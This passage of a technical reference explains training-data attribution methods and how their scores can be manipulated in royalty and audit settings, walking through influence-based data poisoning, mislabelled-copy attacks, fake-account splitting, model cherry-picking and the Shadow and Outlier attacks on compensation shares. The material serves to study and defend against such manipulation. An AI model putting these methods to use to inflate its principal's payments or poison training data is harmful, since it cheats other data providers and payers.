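# Robustness of training-data attribution scores to adversarial manipulation

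## Attribution scores and who gains by changing them

Training-data attribution is the estimation of how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's output or performance. An attribution method produces a score for each training example, or one score for all the data from a provider. The idea comes from robust statistics, where the concern was that a single outlier could distort a regression line. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe the purpose of attribution as apportioning "credit (and blame)" for a model's behaviour among its training examples. A musician's royalties or the outcome of a lawsuit against a company may depend on a score, which gives the people affected a reason to manipulate it.

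The developer of an app that names garden plants from photographs might train its model on pictures from a botanical garden, a seed company and a club of amateur photographers. When the app correctly identifies a foxglove in a user's photo, an attribution method gives every training photograph a number for that answer. The number is well above zero for pictures that pushed the model towards "foxglove", about zero for most of the cacti, and below zero for a foxglove labelled as something else. Each provider's score is the sum of the numbers for its pictures. If the developer divides its subscription income according to these scores, each provider has a reason to care about them, because one provider's gain reduces the others' shares.

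### How methods compute a score

All these methods are meant to estimate how the model would change if it were retrained without a given example. Leave-one-out scoring measures this change directly, but it takes one extra training run per example, which is impractical for a large model with millions of examples. The result also varies with details such as the random seed, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out.

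An influence function is a formula that estimates the real effect from gradients and curvature, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from statistics into modern machine learning. With the sign and scale set so that the result approximates the rise in test loss after removal, it reads:

$$\text{score}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

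Here $z$ is the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test case, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each model parameter changes. $H$ is the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which contains the second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training set. A positive score means that the training example helped, because the loss on the test case would be higher without it.

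The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the pull of this one example on the parameters. The pull is stronger for a photograph that the model gets badly wrong than for one it already gets right, so outliers can have large scores. The inverse curvature matrix $H^{-1}$ converts the pull into an estimated shift of the parameters. The same pull shifts a parameter further when the rest of the training data constrain it less. The test gradient then converts the shift into a change in the loss on the foxglove picture.

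Suppose the model has only two parameters, with curvature 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). A photograph with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.25 before the division by $n$. One with gradient (0, 1) scores 4, sixteen times as much, although the two gradients have the same length.

Koh and Liang tested each part of the estimate on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss term, they overestimated the influence of many images that had almost none. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, although many did harm. They also tested the estimate on a logistic regression over 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, retrained without each one in turn, and found that the predicted and measured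 changes matched closely. This is a favourable setting, because the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its exact minimum, and deep networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang report that the estimates remain informative for deep networks, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Forming and inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient. Other methods simplify the calculation further. The gradient dot product drops $H$ and multiplies the test gradient by the training gradient, so both photographs in the two-parameter example would score 1. TracIn, a well-known variant, sums such products over checkpoints that the developer saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate. TRAK,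 which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a curvature term but shrinks it. It treats the trained network as a linear model around its final parameters, compresses every gradient by random projection, applies the influence formula in that smaller space, and averages the result over several trained models. In all these methods, the training gradient comes from the provider's own data, so it is the factor that a provider can shape most directly.

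Retraining-based scores have a quirk of their own. Suppose the botanical garden and the club both supply good foxglove pictures, either set alone raises accuracy on foxgloves from 60% to 80%, and having both adds nothing more. Removing either set then changes nothing, and leave-one-out gives each provider zero. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, averages an example's added value over all groups of other examples it could join:

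$$\phi_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $S$ is a group that does not contain example $i$, and $V$ is the performance of a model trained on a group. The same formula works with whole providers in place of single examples. The garden adds 20 points when its data comes first and none when the club's data is already there, so its score is the average, 10. The club also scores 10, and the two scores add up to the whole gain. An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible group, so in practice people estimate the scores by sampling.

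Researchers usually test attribution methods in three ways. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and measure how well the scores predict the retrained models' outputs. They delete the highest-scored examples, retrain, and rate the method higher the more the output changes. Or they plant mislabelled or otherwise marked examples in the training set and check how highly the method ranks them.

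All three tests assume that nobody is trying to change the score. The researcher fixes the training data before scoring them, and nobody whose income or reputation depends on the ranking helps choose them. Even the planted examples are designed to damage or mark the model, not to fool the attribution method. A good result therefore supports using the method on data that nobody has manipulated to change the scores, but it is weak evidence of how the method performs when a provider has studied the scoring rule.

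### Who wants a score moved

In a payment scheme, every provider wants its own score higher. Most also want other providers' scores lower, since music services commonly divide a fixed pool in proportion to use. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for royalties on AI-generated music, uses this pro-rata rule in its economic analysis. The party that pays can also gain from changed scores. If the plant app's developer bought the seed company's pictures outright and owes royalties on the club's, it saves money whenever influence is attributed to the seed company instead of the club. Some ways of raising a score are welcome, such as the club taking better photographs. The problem is a score that changes when the data's real effect on the model has not.

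Several of these preferences reverse in an audit, where a regulator, court or licensing body uses scores to check which data shaped a model and a high score may count against the developer. A developer that trained on recordings without permission wants those recordings to score low and licensed or public-domain music to score high instead. A rights holder with a claim against the developer wants the opposite. The scores could also come to matter in infringement cases. US courts typically look for access to a work and similarity to it, and Deng and colleagues present attribution as a technical means of verifying access and influence. The developer also tends to hold the model, the data and the training records, so it has more room to manipulate the scores than any outside data provider.

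Attribution scores can also be used to trace harmful outputs. Suppose the plant app starts telling users that foxglove, which is poisonous, is comfrey, which some people brew as tea. The developer runs an attribution method on the wrong answers to find the photographs responsible. If these are poisoned examples, meaning training examples planted or altered to make the model misbehave, the person who planted them wants their scores near zero or wants another provider to be blamed. A careless provider who mislabelled a batch wants the same. Since the natural remedy is to delete the highest-scored pictures, a competitor might want a rival's good data to score high so that the developer deletes it. Providers can lose money from a high score here, whereas they earn money from one in a payment scheme, so a method that prevents them from inflating their scores may still make it easy to lower them.

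### Payment by attribution in 2025 and 2026

Music is the field where attribution has come closest to affecting payments, but the term has several meanings there. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) separates training-data attribution from output-based attribution, which searches the training set for works that resemble a generated track, and from input-based attribution, which records the music used as input for a particular generation. A commercial service that advertises "attribution" may offer any of these or a mixture.

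At least two commercial arrangements are meant to base payments on such a measure. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM licensed music to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs. A company named Sureel was to trace those songs back to the human works behind them (Desmarais, 2025, for Euronews). STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an approved attribution provider and to report which works influenced its outputs, and to what extent.

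The scores determine only part of the payments, however. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the licensed works. Payment for generated music is meant to follow attribution, but where attribution gives no reliable basis, STIM will go by how the service used the works in its training data. STIM calls the technology "relatively new and untested" and at first asks licensees for monthly analyses to evaluate it. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives no concrete example of a payment but partly describes the method. According to a patent, Sureel's system learns "static attribution vectors" while the model trains and uses them to calculate a percentage of influence for each training example. Because the technology is proprietary, it is hard for outsiders to tell how closely those percentages match the real effect.

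A rights holder who does badly under attribution may do better under the fallback, and so may gain if the scores come to look unreliable.

Beatoven.ai promises to go further with Maestro, a music generator it launched in August 2025. Maestro relies on a firm called Musical AI to identify which licensed songs contribute to each generated track and to distribute payments accordingly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Beatoven.ai launches ‘fully licensed’ music AI model*. SiliconIndia's *Beatoven AI Debuts Maestro for Text to Music with Artist Payouts* puts the contributors' share at 30% of the revenue linked to their samples. Both articles are launch reports, and neither gives a sum that any artist received.

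For now, both arrangements admit few people who could game them. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* explains that the society's licence covers only rights holders it has specifically consulted, and Maestro's training data came from a short list of named partners. A scheme open to public uploads would admit more people who could game it, and STIM intends to expand.

Other projects are at the planning or trial stage:

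- SOCAN (2026), Canada's largest member-owned music rights organisation, recognised Musical AI in July 2026 as an approved attribution partner, with payment to creators as a future goal.
- The distributor Symphonic signed with Sureel the same month, but the companies named no AI developers and gave no revenue terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG’s Sureel teams up with Symphonic*.
- IMPEL and IMPF, two organisations of independent music publishers, are testing Sureel's system on selected works in a closed environment, as Music Week's *IMPEL and IMPF collaborate on sandbox project with Sureel AI* describes.

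STIM's licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the ‘world’s first AI license for music’*. In June 2026 Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies, agreed to buy Sureel. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Sureel will stay a standalone platform serving the wider industry, and does not suggest that any score has been interfered with. The deal would still give a company with a very large catalogue to be scored ownership of one of the firms that do the scoring.

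Musicians can also be paid for AI training in other ways. LANDR (2026), a music distributor, announced first payouts for July 2026 in a programme with more than 30,000 artists. It offers an advance of $5 per track and passes on 25% of net revenue from licensing its datasets, divided according to the number of tracks each artist contributed rather than by influence score. The larger sums are in the licensing deals that Universal and Warner made with the music generators Udio and Suno in late 2025, where the dispute is over whether the labels pass any of the money on to musicians. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings for AI use without paying the musicians, as Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) recounts.

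Research on attribution-based royalties is ahead of the contracts. Deng and colleagues propose "Generative Content ID", named after the YouTube system that gives rights holders a share of the revenue from videos using their music. It would trace the value of a generated piece to the training tracks that causally influenced it, using a gradient-based method to approximate retraining. On public and industry data, they found a reasonably high correlation between that method and actual retraining. Perceived similarity, the usual legal proxy, identified the most influential tracks but agreed poorly with influence overall. In their simulations, the choice of distribution rule could make incomes much more concentrated or much more even. The proposal is a working paper with experiments and is not used to pay anyone. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent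 skew* (2026) is also not used for payments, but it offers a new scoring method and notes that such methods could inform the distribution of royalties.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) starts from the unreliability of attribution scores. It models the contract between a music platform and a creator, scores whole catalogues instead of single songs, and concludes that the platform does best to pay royalties when attribution to a catalogue is precise and a fixed licence fee when it is noisy. This is a sensible answer to random error. Manipulation by a catalogue's owner is harder to account for in the contract, because it could produce a high, stable score that appears precise, and the platform would then keep paying royalties on it.

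## What counts as manipulating an attribution score

When a provider alters its data and the attribution score rises, the data's real effect on the model, meaning how the model would change if it were retrained without that data, may be the same as before. The altered data may also have become more influential, in which case the method has measured the change correctly. A better attribution method would correct an inflated score but would not address influence that someone had deliberately built into the data.

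### Three measures

Score gain is the score after manipulation divided by the score of the same data left honest. Real gain is the same ratio for the real effect. Dividing one by the other gives the unmatched gain:

$$\text{unmatched gain} \;=\; \frac{\text{score gain}}{\text{real gain}}$$

A value of 1 means the score moved exactly as far as the real effect did. All three measures are this reference's own, and papers on attacks may report only the first. For instance, *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports how many times larger an attacker's compensation share became, which is the attacker's share of the top-ranked places that earn payment.

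Suppose the seed company's photographs for the plant app would score 40 unaltered, and retraining without them would lower the app's accuracy by 2 percentage points. The company alters the photographs before uploading them, and they now score 120, while retraining without them lowers accuracy by 3 points. The score gain is 3, the real gain is 1.5 and the unmatched gain is 2. If the other providers' scores total 60 throughout, and the developer divides $1,000 in proportion to the scores, the company's income rises from $400 to $667. If the score had risen only in proportion to the real effect, it would have reached 60 and the company would have earned $500. The other $167 comes at the other providers' expense, without any matching change in the model.

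Someone who wants to hide data aims for an unmatched gain below 1. If a poisoned photograph keeps its full effect on the model while its score falls to a tenth of its original value, the unmatched gain is 0.1.

The ratios are useless when the honest score or the honest effect is zero or negative, and plain differences have to be used instead. The ratios also depend on the payment rule. If only the 100 highest-scored pictures per test case earn anything, an honest photographer who improves slightly and moves from 101st place to 99th goes from no payment to a full one, so a large jump in income does not prove cheating. An unmatched gain of 1 shows only that the score is accurate, which does not help a payer much if the real effect was itself engineered.

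### Crafting real influence

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence functions can be used to alter training images so that a model's loss on a chosen test image increases. They used a network that tells dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images and all but the top layer frozen. They used the influence function to calculate which small change to each pixel of a training image would most increase the loss on the test image, rather than to estimate the effect of removing the training image. They then changed the pixels in that direction, retrained, and repeated the process up to 100 times.

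The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering a single training image flipped the prediction on 57% of those 591, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, with its own altered training set, so these figures do not mean that ten images wrecked the whole classifier. In another test, though, altering one ambiguous training image that contained both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

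The changes to the pictures were too small to see. Each altered picture had the same 8-bit representation as the original, so the changes would vanish if a provider saved it as an ordinary 8-bit file. In the features that feed the network's top layer, however, the altered pictures moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. Their influence is therefore real, and an accurate attribution method should report it as strong. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

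An attacker can also change the influence of other people's data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied membership inference, a privacy attack in which an attacker tries to determine whether an example was in the training set. This is easy if the example changes the model a lot and nearly impossible if it changes nothing, so they looked for planted data that would increase a chosen example's influence on the model.

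The attack adds copies of the chosen image to the training data, all with the same wrong label. If the model has seen a ship labelled "frog" several times, the correctly labelled ship becomes an outlier, and including it in training visibly changes the model's output. For one ship picture, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training data. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, the confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% with the original present and from 0% to 2.4% without it. Across 250 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the share of training images that the attacker correctly identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

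Detection rose most for ordinary pictures. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised detection from 0.1% to 43%, whereas detection hardly changed for images that were already outliers. Tramèr and colleagues measured detection and computed no attribution scores, so the experiment is evidence only about the real effect. It matters for attribution because the owner of the ship picture did nothing, so a developer that notices her picture has become unusually influential and cuts her payment or deletes the picture would punish the wrong person.

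The developer can limit anyone's influence. When Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss of each training example at 1, one mislabelled copy still helped the attacker a little, but further copies weakened the attack. A far stricter cap lowered test accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### Influence and usefulness

Influence is how much the data change the model in any direction, while usefulness is how much they improve it at the task the payer cares about. The research literature distinguishes attribution from data valuation in roughly this way, and *RL-IF* (2026) describes data valuation as assigning value according to the contribution to model quality or downstream utility.

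Bad data can be extremely influential. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, but first removed children from the training set until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of them, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, and three of the four pushed the prediction the wrong way. Koh and Liang also flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam data set and found that checking the most influential emails repaired it faster than checking emails at random or those with the highest loss.

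The sign of the score solves part of the problem, because a harmful example scores below zero on the test case it harms. But each score covers only one test case. A photograph of a foxglove in fog may help the app with one user's misty picture and hurt it on several clear ones, and the developer can see this only by adding up scores over test cases that resemble what users photograph. Generated music often has no right answer to compare against, so the score measures what pushed the model towards a particular song, which may be bad.

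Data Shapley comes closer to what a payer wants because it is based on the trained model's performance. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the counterfactual effect on parameters that influence functions measure. However, Shapley scores are only as good as the performance measure. They are also less useful to an auditor. A court that wants to know whether a recording shaped a model does not care whether it improved the model, so crafted influence that cheats a payer may be what an audit should find.

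*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method for image generators, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

### Manipulation and estimation error

Attribution scores can also be wrong when nobody is attacking them. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining across networks of increasing size. On handwritten digits, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image and retrained without each one in turn. The rank correlation between estimated and measured influence was 0.87 for a small network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Training choices also mattered. On a tiny data set about iris flowers, the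 correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it.

Retraining is also a somewhat noisy measure. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. When they trained the model a little longer on the full data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, a shift that can obscure the effect of leaving out a single picture. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Measuring a real gain therefore calls for averaging over several retrainings and removing a provider's whole contribution at once. Basu and colleagues also suggest measuring groups of examples in large models.

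Researchers disputed for some time why influence functions do badly in deep networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because the reason was still unclear to them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) had already given a partial answer, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted. On this account, influence functions in a network that has not fully converged estimate how the model would change if one raised or lowered its loss on a single example while keeping its parameters and outputs close to their current values, rather than how it would change with retraining.

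Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score depends on which behaviour one measures, what one does to the training example, and how the model is then supposed to respond. Two methods that differ in any of these can rank the data differently even if each computes its own quantity exactly. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch, and reserve "approximation error" for a method's failure to compute its own quantity accurately.

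Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with a fifth of its labels wrong and used TracIn to find the bad labels. TracIn reached an average precision of 0.35 when they measured influence on the loss, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. Measuring influence on the model's raw output for the correct class raised the figure to 0.60. No attacker was involved in either result, so a score that differs from the real effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

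Manipulation differs from ordinary error in that somebody chooses it. Random errors help a provider about as often as they hurt it, unless the provider can pick among them. Suppose the photography club could submit any of 50 equally useful batches of pictures, and the scoring error on each is random, with a standard deviation of 10%. The club gains nothing on average by submitting a batch without knowing its score, but if it can see all the scores first and submit only the highest-scoring one, it should expect a score about 22% too high. This is manipulation even though the error on each score is within the method's ordinary range.

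Manipulation can be defined as a choice that someone makes because of its effect on a score, and that changes the score more than it changes the quantity the score is supposed to measure. In an audit, that quantity is the data's real effect on the model, and in most payment schemes it is the data's usefulness. An evaluator can estimate how much the choice itself moved the score by comparing its effect with that of an arbitrary change of the same size, as Wang and colleagues did by adding random noise to their images.

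Someone other than the provider can also manipulate the scores. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calls influence scores "fragile" because a small change to the test image changes them. In the influence formula, only the test gradient depends on the test image, so a person who picks or edits the test cases can change the ranking of training examples without touching the training data or the model.

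### Five hard cases

The easiest case to judge is one owner posing as several. In the earlier Data Shapley example, the botanical garden and the club each had enough foxglove pictures to raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, and each scored 10. Now the garden splits its collection between two accounts, and either half is still enough to reach 80%. Whichever of the three accounts comes first adds all 20 points, so each scores 6.7 and the garden's total rises to 13.3, a score gain of 1.33. The photographs and the trained model are unchanged. The garden's real effect is zero before and after the split, because the club's pictures alone keep accuracy at 80%. Computing a real gain would mean dividing by zero, but the differences can still be compared. The garden's score rose by 3.3 points and its real effect did not change. The club is plainly wronged, because it loses a third of its credit. The same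 division would be fair if the garden's two accounts belonged to different owners, so the deception is about who owns the accounts, and even a perfectly precise attribution method would not reveal it. Adding up scores photograph by photograph would remove the advantage in this example, because the split leaves the photographs unchanged.

When an example has been copied, the unmatched gain can be misleading unless it is computed for the original and the copy together. Suppose a club member has a foxglove picture that adds 6 points of accuracy, and the seed company uploads a copy. Data Shapley gives 3 points to each. Removing only one of the pictures now changes nothing, since the other is still there. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same effect when they explain that plain copies would not have helped them because the model learns the image whether or not the original is present. The member's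 real effect has fallen to zero while her score has only halved, so her unmatched gain is infinite, which seems to show that she manipulated her score. Together, the two pictures score 6 and removing both lowers accuracy by 6 points, so the total is right, but the company has taken half of the member's credit.

Methods that add up influence can also get the total wrong by giving each near-duplicate almost the full score, which reduces every other provider's share. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) traces this over-counting to ignoring interactions between examples. But duplicates are often innocent. Two visitors may photograph the same flower bed on the same morning, and then splitting the credit seems right. *A Human-Centric Framework* raises a related question, whether a second fiction data set is worth less once a language model has already trained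 on one.

A provider can also perturb an example until it is influential but useless. Wang and colleagues made barely visible changes to images and raised the attacker's compensation share to between about two and six times its honest value. Compensation share is a score, so its rise doesn't show whether the altered images also changed the model more. If they did not, the unmatched gain is large and a more accurate method would help. If they did, the unmatched gain may be close to 1, and only a check on usefulness would catch the problem. The payer is wronged either way because it pays more for images that are no better than before, and under a fixed pool the other providers also lose income.

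In the fourth case, "attack" may be the wrong word. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which each participant keeps its data at home and sends only model updates. One participant generates synthetic images, mostly of classes that it lacks, and its share of the credit rises. The shared model's accuracy also rose in one setting, from 70% to 77%, although it fell in others. Where accuracy rises, the participant's score, its real effect on the model and the usefulness of its data may all have risen together, so it is hard to say who was harmed. The other participants receive a smaller share, but that happens whenever somebody brings better data. The participant intended to raise its score, but so does a photographer who buys a better lens. If it promised real images, as a hospital contributing scans would, it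 broke a promise about where the data came from. Where the score rose and the model got worse, the payer has a complaint about the score itself.

In the last case, the developer can leave the data alone and pick another model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) studies this possibility. The plant app's developer might train twenty equally accurate versions and release the one in which the club's pictures score lowest. Given how much scores vary with the training run and with settings such as weight decay, the versions may well differ enough for this to work.

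The club's photographs may really matter less in the released version, so comparing the score with that model's own behaviour could show no sign of manipulation. If the real effect is instead measured as an average over many runs of the same training recipe, the released model's score is too low, and the selection becomes visible. A developer who changes the recipe also changes the average, so only the reason for the change is left to examine. Choosing a version because it runs faster on a phone wrongs nobody, even if the club's income falls, but choosing it to reduce the royalties wrongs the club. The club will have trouble proving this because it sees only one of the twenty models the developer saw.

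## Altering contributed data to raise its score

A provider controls its own files until it hands them over, so the most direct way to raise its score is to alter them first. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found little to no systematic research on this possibility. They set out a threat model, which specifies who attacks, what they want, what they can see and what they can change, and then tested two ways of altering data, the Shadow Attack and the Outlier Attack.

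### Payment for the top places

The developer in their scheme collects data in rounds. It trains and releases a model, then gathers more data and retrains on the larger set. The plant app might work this way, taking in new photographs every spring. The rounds help an attacker, because a provider that contributes in the second round can already use the model from the first.

Payment depends on places. For each test case, the attribution method ranks all the training examples, and the $k$ highest each earn a place. A provider's compensation share is the fraction of all these places that its data hold:

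$$c(A) \;=\; \frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|\,A\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(v)\,\big|$$

Here $A$ is the provider's set of examples, $V$ is the set of test cases, and $\mathrm{Top}_k(v)$ contains the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for test case $v$.

Suppose the plant app's developer computes attribution scores for 200 users' photographs and, for each one, pays the providers of the 100 highest-scoring training photographs. That makes 20,000 paid places. The seed company supplied 100 of the 10,000 training photographs, so it would hold 200 places, a share of 0.01, if the places were spread evenly. If it alters its photographs and they take 400 places, its share rises to 0.02, and the other providers lose 200 places between them even though their photographs have not changed.

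Under this rule, a photograph ranked first earns no more than one ranked 100th, so an attacker gains little from one enormous score and needs many photographs that just cross the threshold on many test cases. If its unaltered photographs already score slightly below the threshold, a small increase can multiply its income, but the same increase earns nothing if they score far below it. The rule also ignores negative scores, so a photograph that helps on some test cases loses nothing for doing harm on others.

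In both attacks, the provider changes only its own contribution and does not need access to the internals of the developer's model. The Shadow Attack requires knowing what kind of data the developer's application handles. The Outlier Attack does not, but the provider must be able to send inputs to the released model and read its predictions.

### The Shadow Attack

The attacker cannot compute the score that determines the payment, because it comes from a model that the developer has yet to train, partly on data the attacker never sees. The Shadow Attack instead uses shadow training, a technique that privacy researchers commonly use in membership inference. The attacker gathers data like the developer's, which for the plant app could be public photographs of garden plants, and trains stand-in models on them. It then makes small changes to the photographs it plans to contribute, chosen to raise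 their scores on the stand-ins, and contributes the altered versions.

The attacker also needs a score to optimise. Wang and colleagues used the gradient dot product as a substitute for methods that need more computation, which a developer might run. Influence functions and TRAK multiply the same two gradients with a curvature term in between, so a change that raises the dot product has a fair chance of raising those scores too.

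It is easiest to see what the attacker can exploit in the last layer of a classifier, where the dot product splits into two factors:

$$\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z) \;=\; \big[(p_{\text{test}}-y_{\text{test}})\cdot(p-y)\big]\;\times\;\big[\phi_{\text{test}}\cdot\phi\big]$$

$p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, $y$ is a list with a 1 at the correct label and zeros elsewhere, and $\phi$ is the list of features that the rest of the network passes to the last layer. The first factor measures how much the model's errors on the two pictures point in the same direction, and the second measures how similar their features are.

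Suppose the app chooses only between foxglove and comfrey. It correctly identifies a user's foxglove with 80% confidence and the seed company's foxglove photograph with 90% confidence. The errors are (−0.2, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the first factor is 0.04. If the company alters its photograph until the model is only 50% sure, the photograph's error becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and the factor rises to 0.2. This makes the score five times as high, provided that the features overlap as much as before. The company could also move the photograph's features closer to those of typical users' pictures without changing the model's confidence. An attacker with stand-in models can calculate both factors and raise either.

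The substitute, a dot product, leaves out the curvature term, which can matter a great deal. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) examined the matrix that serves as this term in TRAK, using the features of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The variance of the features was about 271,000 times larger in the direction where they varied most than in the direction where they varied least, and TRAK divides by these variances. A dot product treats all directions alike, so an attacker who follows it may make most of its small changes in directions that barely raise the TRAK score. The Shadow Attack worked despite this, and an attacker who knew the method in use and optimised for it directly might well do better.

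Scores vary between training runs, so a photograph that scores high on the attacker's stand-in model may not score high on the developer's model. An attacker can reduce this risk by training several stand-ins and keeping only the changes that raise the score on all of them.

### The Outlier Attack

Many attribution methods tend to give high scores to outliers, which the Outlier Attack exploits. One reason, shown by the two-factor formula, is that the model's error is larger on an unusual image. In methods with a curvature term, unusual features also count for more. Li, Li and Chen measured self-influence, the score an example receives when it serves as its own test case. They mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and found that these had, on average, 5.12 times the self-influence of the rest.

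However, if payment depends on a picture's scores on users' pictures, a high score on itself earns nothing. A photograph of a lorry labelled "foxglove" would produce a large error, but its features would overlap little with those of real foxgloves, so its score on them might be very low. The seed company would also struggle to explain it. The attacker wants a photograph that looks to people like an ordinary, correctly labelled foxglove but is unusual to the model.

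Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model fail, have this property. In the Outlier Attack, the provider starts from a normal photograph, makes a small change, sends the result to the released model and keeps the change if the model's confidence in "foxglove" falls. After many such queries, the photograph looks much as before, but the model classifies it as comfrey. The provider does not need stand-in models, gradients or knowledge of which photographs other people contributed.

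An altered photograph of this kind should score highest on foxgloves that are already hard for the app to identify, because it has similar features and the model makes a similar error on it. Its score on real pictures of comfrey is likely to be negative, since it trains the model to label something comfrey-like as a foxglove. Under the payment rule, the attacker gains places for the difficult foxgloves and loses none for the comfrey.

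The developer retrains the model with the altered photographs in the training set before computing any payment, and the new model may learn them. If it assigned 95% probability to the label of the altered photograph in the earlier example, the error would shrink to (−0.05, 0.05) and the first factor to 0.02, half its value for the unaltered photograph.

Wang and colleagues prove that an altered point's score carries over from the model the attacker can query to the model the developer trains next. The influence formula gives one intuition for why this could hold. One example among $n$ shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so two models that differ by a small batch of data should be close. This intuition is weakest for large networks, which can fit individual pictures almost perfectly.

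Under the theorem, a low score carries over as faithfully as a high one, so the theorem does not show that the alteration raises the score. The argument for a gain rests instead on the tendency of outliers to score high, which people have observed in many methods but the theorem does not prove, so experiments have to test whether the attack works.

### How much the share rose

Wang and colleagues ran experiments in five settings, covering image classification and text generation. In their abstract, they write that the Shadow Attack inflates compensation "by at least 200%" and that the Outlier Attack achieves 185% to 643%. These percentages are ratios of the manipulated share to the original share, so 200% means that the share doubled, although an increase "by 200%" would ordinarily mean that it tripled. The score gain was therefore at least 2 for the Shadow Attack and between 1.85 and 6.43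 for the Outlier Attack. A provider that honestly earned $9,500 from a $1 million fund would get about $17,600 with the weakest Outlier Attack result and about $61,000 with the strongest.

Two of the Shadow Attack ratios do not match the shares printed beside them. Wang and colleagues report 456.1% and 217.3%, but dividing the rounded shares gives about 487% and 224%. Rounding could explain some of the difference, and so could averaging the ratios from several runs instead of dividing the averages. The attack succeeded by either calculation, but the third digit of these figures is unreliable.

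Random noise alone can raise a provider's share, so a noise control is important for interpreting an attack's gain. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding random noise to the images raised the share from 0.0095 to 0.0125, a factor of 1.32. If an attack doubled the original share in this setting, the share would reach 0.0190, but noise alone would account for almost a third of the rise. Compared with noisy images, the attack would raise the share by a factor of about 1.5. The attacker would still gain an advantage from studying the model, but a considerably smaller one than the doubling suggests.

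The control also supports the premise of the Outlier Attack, since noise makes images unusual without targeting anything. Honest providers may benefit in the same way. A member of the photography club with a grainy old camera might earn more than one with a good camera, and the developer would then pay extra for worse pictures.

The spread between 185% and 643% is weak evidence of which attribution method is easiest to manipulate. Wang and colleagues tested each method on different data and models, so a high ratio may come from the method, the network, the kind of data, or a low honest share. Ranking the methods would require every method to score the same attacked data.

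The compensation share also doesn't show the unmatched gain, because it doesn't measure the real effect. The real effect may have risen too, as it did for Koh and Liang's altered images. If so, the altered photographs would have deserved part of their places, in the narrow sense that the model would be different without them.

### Inflating memorisation scores

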